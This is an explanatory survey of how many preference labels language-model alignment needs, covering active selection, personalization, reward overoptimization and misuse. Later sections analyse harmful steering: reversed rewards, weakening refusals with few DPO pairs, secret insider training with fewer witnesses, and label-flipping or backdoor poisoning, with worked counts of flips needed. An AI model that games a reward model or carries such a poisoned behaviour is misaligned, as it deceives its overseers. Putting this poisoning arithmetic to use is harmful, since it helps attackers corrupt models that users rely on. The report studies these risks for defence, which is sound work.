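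Guo and colleagues describe the labels in the first experiment as human annotations, but they came from a language model. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced the collection, reports that GPT-4 rated the answers, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) counts 255,864 rated answers. The result may still hold for human labels, but the experiment is not evidence that it does.

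### Explaining the disagreement

| Study | Source of labels | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated by a larger reward model | Random pairs from a fixed model | About a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated by a larger reward model | Offline RLHF | Less than a tenth of the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs, also collected online | No consistent gain |
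| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model as judge | Random pairs and fixed rules | As little as one-sixth of the labels |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 or a reward model | Whole collection or a random half | Slightly better with a tenth, and 0.2 to 3.4 points better with half |

None of these studies collected new labels from people. The two 2026 papers on online training appear to conflict mostly because they use different baselines. Both could be right if online collection produced most of the tenfold saving. They disagree only about whether selecting what to label helps once the labels compare the current policy's answers.

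One possible reason is that the selection rules differ. The ensemble selects pairs whose winner is uncertain, while the rule that Oh and colleagues tested favors pairs with large gaps in the policy's implicit scores, where the label is usually predictable. Large gaps did help DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but the answers there came from 30 models of very different strengths. When a single small model writes all the answers, a large gap in its implicit scores may not reflect a difference in quality.

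How the labels are used could matter just as much. In the information-directed algorithm, each batch of 64 labels improves a reward model, which then scores 2,048 answers to train the policy. What the reward model learns from one label can therefore affect the scores of many other answers. DPO trains only on the labelled pairs, so a label that resolves a subtle uncertainty may have less effect than one on a pair of answers that obviously differ. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* results fit this explanation, since choosing the most uncertain pairs was clearly worse than random selection for DPO but not for fitting a reward model.

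Other differences seem less likely to be decisive. The models are similar in size, at nine and seven billion parameters. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little when a model has strong pretrained knowledge, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model has such knowledge too. The range of prompts could matter more, but the two papers found the opposite of the expected effect: selection should help more on narrow tasks, where a random pair is more likely to repeat what an earlier pair taught.

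An experiment to settle this would collect all its labels online and keep the starting model, the prompts and the 16 candidate answers the same. It would train with a reward model and with DPO, in each case choosing pairs at random, by ensemble variance, and by the rule of Oh and colleagues. The DPO versions would need a separate ensemble to choose the pairs. If ensemble variance beat random selection under both kinds of training, the likely cause of the differing results would be the rule that Oh and colleagues tested. If it did so only with a reward model, the likely cause would be DPO. If it did so with neither, the gain from selection in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* would probably depend on its simulator or on details the paper leaves out.

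The experiment would need several runs of each combination, win rates at several label counts, and benchmark accuracy to detect collapses. Simulated labels would be enough for a first round if a different model judged the results. The researchers could then repeat the most important comparison, random pairs against ensemble variance with a reward model, with people providing the labels and a separate group judging the results. At 20,000 labels for each version, running both once would take 40,000 labels.

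## What pretrained knowledge supplies and what few labels leave open

A simulated robot starts out moving at random and has to learn every useful movement during training. A language model, by contrast, can already write polite letters, curt replies, refusals and apologies before anyone labels its answers, because it was pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text that included them. On one account, labels only have to select which of these behaviours the model should use, which takes much less information than teaching it a new one.

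### Selecting a behaviour

Suppose refusing a dangerous request scores 1 point higher than complying. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, the ideal policy's odds of refusing are about 22,000 times the starting model's. If the starting model refuses 1% of the time, the ideal policy refuses 99.6% of the time. If the starting model refuses once in a trillion attempts, the ideal policy refuses only about once in 45 million. The same reward makes refusal the usual answer only if the starting model already refuses often enough.

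The same reasoning suggests why a few preference pairs can weaken a model's refusals, since a model that has learned to refuse is usually still capable of complying.

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed a general version of this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They suggested that a language model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. As evidence, they showed that a pretrained model could learn to follow instructions well from 1,000 example answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites further evidence that training on example answers mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words. A carefully written prompt can also make a pretrained model follow instructions without further training.

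These findings measure different things, such as examples, changed weights and prompts. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score δ on it, when the program can use the weights θ of a pretrained model:

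C(task, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The model helps compress the text, so words it already gives high probability take up very few bits.

On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of English-to-French translation. About 500 bytes is too little to teach a system arithmetic or French, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

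Carrying as many bits as the first program would take at least 4,358 labels, or about 12,000 at the 0.36 bits per label estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors. These figures don't estimate how many comparisons the task needs, because a shorter program might exist and the measure counts only the finished program, not the data and computing that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to find it. A person giving labels has to do some of that searching too.

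### Changes beyond style

The hypothesis is weaker when applied to the highest scores. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on the mathematics problems with a 151-kilobyte program, and much larger programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that doing better may take considerably more information. They also cite Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), who found that results on many tasks kept improving with more fine-tuning data.

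Post-training, which covers everything developers do after pretraining, can also raise a model's best score. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a small model, reached at best 58.4% on the mathematics problems, and the post-trained version reached 82.8%. On a test of following instructions, the best scores were 49.6% and 70.5%. Solving more mathematics problems correctly is more than a change of style, although the post-training data included training examples for both tests, which may explain part of the gains.

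A model can also lose the ability to use information it still represents. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training mostly changed how models processed the positions after a text and left their representation of the text itself largely intact. In some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available at the point where the model had to answer. The paper concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for the representation of the text but not for the model as a whole.

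Most of this evidence comes from prompts, example answers or several kinds of post-training combined. The clearest evidence on comparisons alone is of damage. For example, Oh and colleagues found losses of benchmark accuracy in models with high win rates. Researchers have also implanted facts in models through users' votes, so preference training can change what a model treats as true.

The selection account therefore explains why some changes need few labels, but it doesn't imply a limit on what training on labels can change. It also can't predict how many labels a particular behaviour needs, because that depends on how likely the behaviour already is and how many alternatives the labels have to rule out.

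### Label counts since 2019

If pretraining does most of the work, one might expect better models to need fewer labels. Published datasets have mostly grown instead.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used about 5,000 human judgements, each a choice of the best of four samples, to train a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or a descriptive style. For summaries it used 60,000, and the models still learned mostly to copy sentences from the original text. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 comparisons for summaries alone, with closer supervision of the labellers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes over a million human comparisons for a general chatbot, collected in weekly batches as the model improved.

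| Project | Year | Who or what gave the labels | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | People | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | People | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | People | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| *Constitutional AI* | 2022 | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | About 135,000 and 183,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | People | About 1.4 million |
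| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | Language models guided by human labels | 26 million |
| Asghari and colleagues | 2026 | A reward model | Under 20,000 to match 200,000 |

The rows don't all use the same unit. Each of InstructGPT's rankings contains between six and 36 comparisons, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. The tasks also became much broader. Five thousand judgements were enough to choose one style of story, while a general chatbot has to respond well to questions about medicine, code and grief. The totals are what developers chose to collect, which may be far more than they needed.

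AI-generated labels made much of the later growth affordable. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness by asking a language model which of two answers better fitted a principle from a list they had written. They kept human labels for helpfulness. UltraFeedback later used GPT-4's ratings for general quality too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), people verified some of the labels, and language models used those examples as a guide to label far more pairs. People then contribute partly by writing instructions and checking labels, so the number of human labels no longer measures how much influence they had.

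AI labels are cheap and consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two AI judges favoured the same answer in 80.7% of the comparisons on which neither was indifferent. Two of the paper's authors agreed on 69.6% of a different set of comparisons, those that both had labelled. The AI judges may have been better at the task, or they may have shared tendencies that people don't have. In the second case, collecting more of their labels would reproduce those tendencies more precisely.

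### Personalization from fifteen answers

A single reward model scores an answer the same way for everyone, even when one person wants a short, formal answer and another wants a long, funny one. Training a separate reward model for each person takes too many labels. In simulations from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained only on one user's comparisons needed over 500 of them to reach its full performance.

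Their method, PReF, assumes that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to a few shared qualities. Person i's reward is a weighted sum of J shared reward functions:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁ φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢJ φJ(x, y)

Each function φ scores an answer on one quality, and the weight λ is how much the person likes or dislikes that quality. If φ₁ measures length and φ₂ measures formality, someone with weights of −1 and 2 prefers short, formal answers and cares more about formality than length. The chance that this person chooses answer A over B follows the Bradley-Terry model, with rᵢ as the score.

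PReF does not require anyone to define the qualities in advance. It arranges many people's labels in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, then looks for a small number of patterns that reproduce most of the table. These patterns provide a starting point for training a neural network that computes the shared functions. For a new person, the functions stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, with six or eight unknown numbers in these experiments. To collect each label, the system chooses the pair of answers for which the current estimate of the weights leaves the most uncertainty. In one test, random selection needed more than 40 labels to match what this rule achieved with 15.

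Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on volunteers, who each compared answers to 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons determined a person's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a revision of it chosen to suit the person. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval, 57% to 77%). The main text reports 28 volunteers, but the appendix shows results for 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The test didn't include revisions chosen without regard to the person, so some of the gain may have come from the revision itself.

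The 15 answers were only the last part of the data. The shared functions came from simulated users, each with two preferences, such as for brevity and for humour. GPT-4o gave 100 labels for each of the 84 combinations, or 8,400 labels before Shenfeld and colleagues set some aside for testing. Identifying one of 84 equally likely users takes at least 6.4 bits, so 15 well-chosen labels can plausibly be enough. In a second set of experiments, with more varied simulated users based on PRISM, the shared functions took about 110,000 simulated labels.

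Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues independently proposed the same structure in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They learned the shared functions from 60,829 labelled pairs, then used 30 labels to adapt to a new simulated user. With 10 labels, the method predicted a new user's choices correctly about 70% of the time. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same 10 labels in a prompt. The users had deliberately odd tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, so general knowledge of what people like was little help.

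*LoRe* (2025) also learns shared functions and fits new weights for each person. As *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains, LoRe builds these functions on the internal representations of an existing reward model, so it also relies on the labels that trained that model, which are easy to overlook.

Barreto and colleagues also analysed who should provide the shared labels. If m people each give n labels, and the number of people is large, their bound on the error grows roughly in proportion to

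√( (W/n + B) / m )

where W measures how much the prediction error varies within one person's labels and B how much its average varies between people. More labels from the same people reduce only W/n. If W and B are equal, 1,000 labels from ten people give a value about seven times as large as one label from each of 1,000 people. A small group can therefore leave large gaps in what the model knows about everyone else, however many labels each member gives.

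The weights can only adjust qualities that the shared functions represent. If nobody in the original data disagreed about how much a chatbot should say about its sources, there may be no function for that quality. In that case, no setting of the weights can capture a new person's preference about sources. In the volunteer study, some people chose the personalized answer almost every time and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest their small set of qualities may have missed what the second group cared about.

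A system can also learn a person's taste without preference labels. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes one that uses a profile of each user's content instead. On three datasets, it performed within noise of the best method that learns from labels. A few labels are most useful when such a profile is missing or contains little relevant to the choice at hand.

### Overoptimization

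With few labels, a reward model may be right about the answers in its data but wrong about answers that training later produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then trained policies to maximize the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

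For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d (α − κ log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers. The constant α describes the initial improvement, and κ describes how quickly errors in the reward model undo it. The gain is largest when log d = α/κ − 1. When d reaches about 2.7 times its value at that peak, the policy's quality is back to where it started, although the reward model may score it higher than at any earlier point.

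For example, if α is 1 and κ is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7. If a better reward model reduces κ to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. The policy can then move much further from its starting point before the gain starts to fall.

Both constants depend on the size of the reward model and the number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more labels gave better true scores after training, and larger reward models generally improved faster. The threshold also limits the selection account, because these reward models started from pretrained language models, yet a few hundred comparisons weren't enough to teach them which answers were better across a broad range of prompts. PReF needed only 15 comparisons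 because the earlier labels had reduced each person's taste to a few numbers.

The threshold of 2,000 is specific to that setup. The researchers collected the labels on random pairs before training, so, like the early labels in Pong, they didn't cover the policy's behaviour as it improved.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize online posts with DPO and two related methods. They varied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the start, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. With weak penalties, most policies were at their best after the first quarter of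 the data. Each later training step moved the policy further from its starting point, so quality could fall even if the later labels weren't bad.

The cause is that the labels determine so little. A DPO label constrains the relative probability of two answers, and many policies can satisfy all the labels while behaving differently on everything else. When several explanations fit the labels, the model may learn the simplest. For example, if people slightly prefer longer summaries, a model can learn to write long ones, and the smallest of the three models did this most strongly. But correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization, so length was only one of the features involved.

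More labels can also make a policy worse if many of the labelled pairs are too hard for the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO on random halves of a dataset and measured how badly each predicted the labels in the other half. Mostly the same pairs were difficult each time. When they left out the hardest half of the UltraFeedback pairs, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 9 to 16% higher than with ordinary DPO.

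Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset did not repair the damage, which suggests that the difficult pairs were not simply mislabelled. Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs, with the best share of the data rising from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the pairs required distinctions beyond the smaller models' ability. Their method reduces the training data needed but not the number of labels, since every pair needs a label before anyone can measure its difficulty.

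### Perfect training accuracy and no refusals

A policy can also fit its labels almost perfectly without changing its behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to teach refusals to Brazilian Portuguese language models with about 1.7 billion parameters.

The second attempt used pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other was the model's own harmful reply. After 153 training steps, the policy's implicit scores ranked nearly every training pair correctly. But the policy refused none of the 16 unseen harmful requests the researchers gave it, and its answers to the training prompts they tried hadn't changed either.

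The DPO formula helps explain how this can happen. With β at 0.1, the reported average score of 0.85 for the refusals corresponds to an answer becoming about 4,900 times more likely. If a refusal with a particular wording began with a probability of one in a billion, it would still appear only about once in 200,000 attempts. The harmful answers in the pairs became about a sixth as likely, but the model could still give many other harmful answers.

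A model also writes one token at a time, so it has to start a refusal before it can complete one. During DPO training, it receives the whole refusal and adjusts the probability of each token given the ones before it. If most of the improvement falls on the later tokens, the model gets better at completing refusals but still doesn't start them. In a similar explanation, Menezes and colleagues say that the training measure compares two fixed answers, while the first token largely determines what the model does when it writes freely.

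The test produced no refusals in only 16 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval includes true refusal rates as high as 19%. The researchers reported this from an earlier version of the model and did not repeat the run. The result shows that high accuracy on training pairs can occur without a visible change in behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens, especially in larger models.

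Training on example refusals eventually worked. The researchers trained the second version of the model on 1,539 of them, together with helpful answers and general data. It refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with about 1 to 3% before this training, but also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 requests it should have answered. The models and data differed from those in the failed DPO run, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the token-by-token explanation, since training on each example refusal directly raises the probability of the words that begin a refusal.

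## Steering by whoever controls all the labels

Someone who controls all the labels decides which behaviour counts as better, and nobody else's labels contradict them. A short argument connects this power to label efficiency:

1. The learning method works the same way whichever behaviour the labels favour.
2. A method that needs fewer labels costs less to use.
3. Better label efficiency therefore makes harmful training cheaper, along with every other kind.

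Researchers who develop these methods have made most of this argument themselves, though as warnings about what could happen, not as measurements. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) warned that progress in making AI systems behave as people intend, known as alignment, doesn't depend on which values someone chooses, so efficient techniques could also produce capable systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression. A year later, *Constitutional AI* acknowledged that replacing human labels with a model's judgements lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, which also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

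### The same loss for any preference

The losses for reward models and DPO treat all preferences alike. If someone swaps the chosen and rejected samples in every label, the reward function that best fits the new labels is the old one with its sign reversed. It fits equally well, so the reversed labels carry the same amount of information as the originals.

Training the policy is less symmetrical, because training starts from a model that already favours some behaviours. In the earlier refusal example, rewarding the trained model by the same amount for complying would bring its refusals back down from 99.6% to 1%. But a behaviour that the model almost never shows would stay rare under a reward of that size, whether the behaviour is harmful or helpful.

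Undoing alignment can also be easier than instilling it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that pretrained models tend to keep their original behaviour, and that the more deeply developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to that behaviour under reverse fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises this work and reports that training away from alignment consistently produced a lower training loss than training towards it. Larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later.

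This tendency helps someone who wants a model to stop refusing, but it probably hinders someone who wants a behaviour that was rare in the pretraining text, such as loyalty to an obscure movement. The results measure training loss rather than the number of labels, so they don't show how many fewer comparisons a reversal would take.

Methods that save labels by reusing earlier judgements aren't neutral either. Askell and colleagues first trained their preference models on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, then on comparisons for a specific task. With large models, this significantly improved accuracy when only 500 or 5,000 pairs were available for the task. Simple good-or-bad distinctions in the public data worked better than detailed rankings, by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 at 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a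 detailed ranking may have to reorder it when the new task ranks things differently.

This kind of head start is therefore likely to help most with preferences that resemble the earlier ones, though it can help as much with some opposite preferences. PReF, for example, fits each person's weights on a few shared qualities. If politeness is one of those qualities, learning a taste for rudeness takes no more labels than learning a taste for politeness.

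### A reversed reward

An accident at OpenAI showed how precisely well-meant labels can specify bad behaviour. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive style when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because it also turns the penalty for moving away from the starting model into a reward for doing so. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too, so the two errors cancelled and the policy was in effect maximizing

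average of [ −r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The penalty kept the text fluent while training pushed its score as low as possible. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

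The labels were honest, and the labellers were following instructions meant to keep such text out. To do that, they had to train the reward model to detect it. The same information was enough to produce it, so reversing the intended behaviour took no new labels.

The accident doesn't show that a malicious person could get any behaviour they wanted this easily. The bug could produce only the opposite of what the labellers preferred, which is rarely what anyone needs. Reversing every label on helpfulness, for example, would produce a chatbot that answers badly. Someone who wants a model to spread propaganda effectively needs it to stay fluent, knowledgeable and responsive while changing only what it promotes. That takes labels that separate the message from everything else people like about an answer. The 2019 model also had only 774 million parameters and no safety training to overcome.

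Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line. This would help with accidents, as long as labellers see what the current policy writes. It offers little protection if the person in charge wants the harmful result and chooses the labellers.

### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that a model's values may become easier to reverse as its alignment improves. Training a model to tell good from bad may separate that distinction from everything else it has learned. An adversary could then reverse the model's values while keeping the fluency and knowledge a propagandist would need.

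They describe three kinds of adversary:

- Someone with access to the model's internals can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state. This can shift its answers towards one side of a political dispute, and the more cleanly the model separates the two sides, the more precisely the vector works.
- Someone who can only send prompts can try to push the model into a harmful persona.
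- Someone with no control over the model can pass its answers through a second model that rewrites them to fit other values. An autocratic state without a chatbot of its own could run a website that does this with a foreign one.

None of these routes requires human comparisons, so the paradox doesn't depend on label efficiency. If West and Aydin are right, some adversaries would not need human labels.

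Their article is an opinion piece that illustrates the idea with sketches. Its central step is open to doubt because pretraining includes large amounts of both decent and vicious text, so a model may separate the two accurately before anyone aligns it. In that case, alignment would add little to an adversary's power.

The finding that deeply aligned models revert faster is the closest evidence for the paradox, but a model that reverts faster may not be easier to misalign. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and loses 10 percentage points with each batch of reverse training, while another starts at 70% and loses 5. The first model's refusal rate falls twice as fast, but it stays above the second's until nearly six batches have passed. Which model is easier to misalign depends on how low the adversary needs the refusal rate to be.

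Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose making values harder to remove by building them in from the start of pretraining. Existing models would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator, so that the new model learns knowledge and values together. Aydin and colleagues haven't tested the idea, which would require rewriting terabytes or petabytes of text, and they concede that such a model might not adapt easily to very different purposes. If the method worked, it would make retraining harder for honest developers as well as for adversaries.

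### Labels as a share of the cost

How much cheaper label efficiency makes harmful training depends on what else the training requires. If labels make up a share s of the total cost, and a new method needs only 1/k as many, the total falls by a fraction

s × (1 − 1/k)

Labels made up about 59% of the combined cost of labels and computing for an Atari game, according to estimates by Christiano and colleagues. Using a tenth as many labels would have cut that total by 53%. If labels are only 5% of the total, even eliminating them would cut it by only 5%.

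For language models, the share of labels that people supply can be close to zero because another model can supply them, as in *Constitutional AI*. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether a single principle, such as "do what's best for humanity", could make a model relatively harmless. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of more than 100,000 preference pairs in which a reward model scored the writing samples and the model being trained generated its own refusals. People still annotated the instruction-following pairs by hand. Someone who can automate most of the labelling this way gains little from needing a tenth as many human labels.

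Other kinds of fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour with little training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite several studies in which tiny amounts of further training overrode the behaviour that safety training had instilled. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), published in May, reports that just 10 harmless-looking preference pairs weakened models' refusals. The paper notes that commercial fine-tuning services may have safeguards it didn't study, such as human review. Where so few pairs are enough, a more label-efficient method would save almost no labels.

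Weakening refusals is a special case, though, because the model can already comply. Teaching it to promote a particular cause convincingly across thousands of subjects would probably take more data, so label efficiency could matter more.

### Control and access

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more broadly that alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, even as they reduce the risk of a system pursuing its own goals. Their argument concerns future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. To use such a system in a long, complicated plan, a person must be able to make it follow instructions reliably, and alignment techniques provide that control. Training for harmlessness works against misuse, but someone with enough access can remove it.

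Who can misuse a technique depends largely on the access it requires. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to manipulate it with prompts, but RLHF requires at least access to a service that allows fine-tuning. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model however they like, whether they built it, downloaded it or stole it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and say they considered only a few techniques. They also say that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, since a system could be aligned with the interests of everyone it might affect. It seems to them that research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, does not lead to misuse as directly.

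### Censorship so far

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and AI companies are already using alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They focus on governments and the companies that train large models, because people who fine-tune existing models have fewer resources and reach fewer users.

| Case | What happened | Means |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | Reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party | Refusal data, and 20,000 to 70,000 test questions |
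| DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot | Refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and promoted party positions on subjects such as Taiwan | Not specified |
| Yi-large, a Chinese model | Replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal | Presumably a filter on finished answers |
| Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot | Shifted towards Musk's political views | Apparently new instructions in its system prompt |

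These cases are good evidence that powerful actors want to steer models politically and can do it, but they give little reason to think that label efficiency helped. Changing a system prompt or filtering answers takes no labels. A company that can train a large model can easily afford 10,000 refusal prompts, which are not comparisons anyway.

Some of the censorship didn't require control of the model. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because Chinese government control has shaped much of the text available for training.

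The Grok case also shows that low-effort steering can be imprecise. After an update added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. Comparisons might have allowed finer control, since labelers can use them to distinguish provocative answers from hateful ones. Learning from fewer labels could therefore help a censor who wants subtle bias rather than obvious refusals, though none of these cases tests that.

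Ball and Hackemann call for disclosure to independent auditors, tests that can detect political suppression from outside a model, and enough competition to give users an alternative. They don't want alignment research to stop. They also discuss the objection that governments have simpler tools, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability, and identity checks on customers. These measures would apply no matter how few labels a developer had used.

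### Smaller label sets and fewer witnesses

Label efficiency could also make harmful training easier to detect, because small label sets are easier to check. At one minute per comparison, an auditor would need about 3,300 hours to read 200,000 comparisons, but about 330 hours to read 20,000. *Constitutional AI* argues that feedback written in ordinary language is more transparent and easier to improve than a large set of labels.

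Inspecting the labels is not enough, because harmless-looking pairs can weaken a model's refusals. Auditors also have to test the model after training, as the paper that reported this recommends. They also need access to the labels. Ball and Hackemann point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities, but such rules don't help when the state itself is steering the model or when a company is outside their jurisdiction. Publishing the labels is also risky, since anyone could then train a model on them with the preferences reversed.

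If each label takes a minute, ten people working full-time would need about two months to give 200,000 labels. One person could give 20,000 in the same time. The larger project needs ten people who see what the training rewards, any of whom could object, resign or tell a journalist. In the smaller project, the person giving the orders could do all the labelling. *Constitutional AI* raises the related concern that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed.

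### Who would gain from cheaper labels

A large developer, or a government that can give orders to one, can pay people to label or use AI labels, so the cost of labels rarely determines whether it can steer a model. A smaller label set would mostly help it keep the steering secret. Fewer labels wouldn't help someone who can only send prompts, because they can't train the model.

Labelling time matters more to a small group that has downloaded a model and wants a behaviour that AI labellers refuse to judge or judge badly. For example, the group might want propaganda that sounds authentic to a small community with its own dialect. Cutting the labelling from 3,300 hours to 330 could make such a project feasible for a few volunteers.

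But the largest reported savings may be the hardest for this group to obtain. Asghari and colleagues didn't publish enough detail for others to reproduce their savings. DPO is simpler to run, but active selection gave it no consistent advantage in tests by Oh and colleagues.

An insider at a large developer may already have the model, the computing power and the training code, but can't openly recruit labellers for a purpose the employer would forbid. If a method works with a few hundred labels, the insider could write all the labels alone. Whether the insider succeeds then depends mainly on who else can see the training run and who tests the model before release.

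The number of labels required also matters when each target needs separate labels. For a million users, PReF would need 15 million labels, at 15 comparisons each, while learning every user's tastes from scratch would take more than 500 million. Users would supply these labels by choosing the answers they like. A company could use the results to make its chatbot more helpful, or to find out which kind of flattery works on each user. The PReF study measured which answers people preferred, not whether those answers changed what they believed or did.

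## Steering by someone who controls a few of the labels

A contractor who provides some of the labels, or a user whose votes are used in training, has to counteract everyone else's honest labels to steer the system. How many bad labels this takes depends on what the person can change and what they want the system to do.

### What an attacker can change

The developer usually supplies the prompt and both samples, so the worst a contractor can do is pick the wrong sample. Researchers call this label flipping. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) describe it as arguably the most realistic threat to preference data.

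Someone who can add whole pairs has more freedom, because they choose the prompt, both answers and the label. Anyone who contributes to a public dataset may be able to do this, and developers often train on public datasets to save money. *PoisonBench* (2024) points out that developers usually don't know the full history of their preference data.

A chatbot's users can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The model writes every answer, so a user can influence the answers that enter the training data but can't write them.

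The training software could also be malicious. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training service that finds the labels on one topic and reverses some or all of them. A developer who checked only their own copy of the labels would not see the reversals.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Making a model worse at everything takes many bad labels, and ordinary tests are likely to reveal it. Changing its answers on one topic leaves most test results unchanged. The hardest change to notice is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their prompts.

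### 200 labels on one topic

Suppose a developer has 20,000 labels, of which 200 compare the same two kinds of answer on one topic. Honest labellers preferred kind A in 180 and kind B in 20. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's 90% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 2.2.

If A has 180 labels and B has 20, an attacker can reduce the gap to zero by adding 160 labels for B, equal to 0.8% of the original dataset. Flipping takes half as many labels, because each flip removes one from A and gives one to B. After 80 flips, each answer has 100 labels.

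Going further, so that B wins 90% of the time, takes 160 flips or 1,600 added labels. If the developer had only 2,000 labels with the same mix, every figure would be a tenth as large:

| Total labels | Labels on the topic | Result | Flips needed | Added labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 180 for A, 20 for B | Tie | 80 | 160 |
| 20,000 | 180 for A, 20 for B | B wins 90% | 160 | 1,600 |
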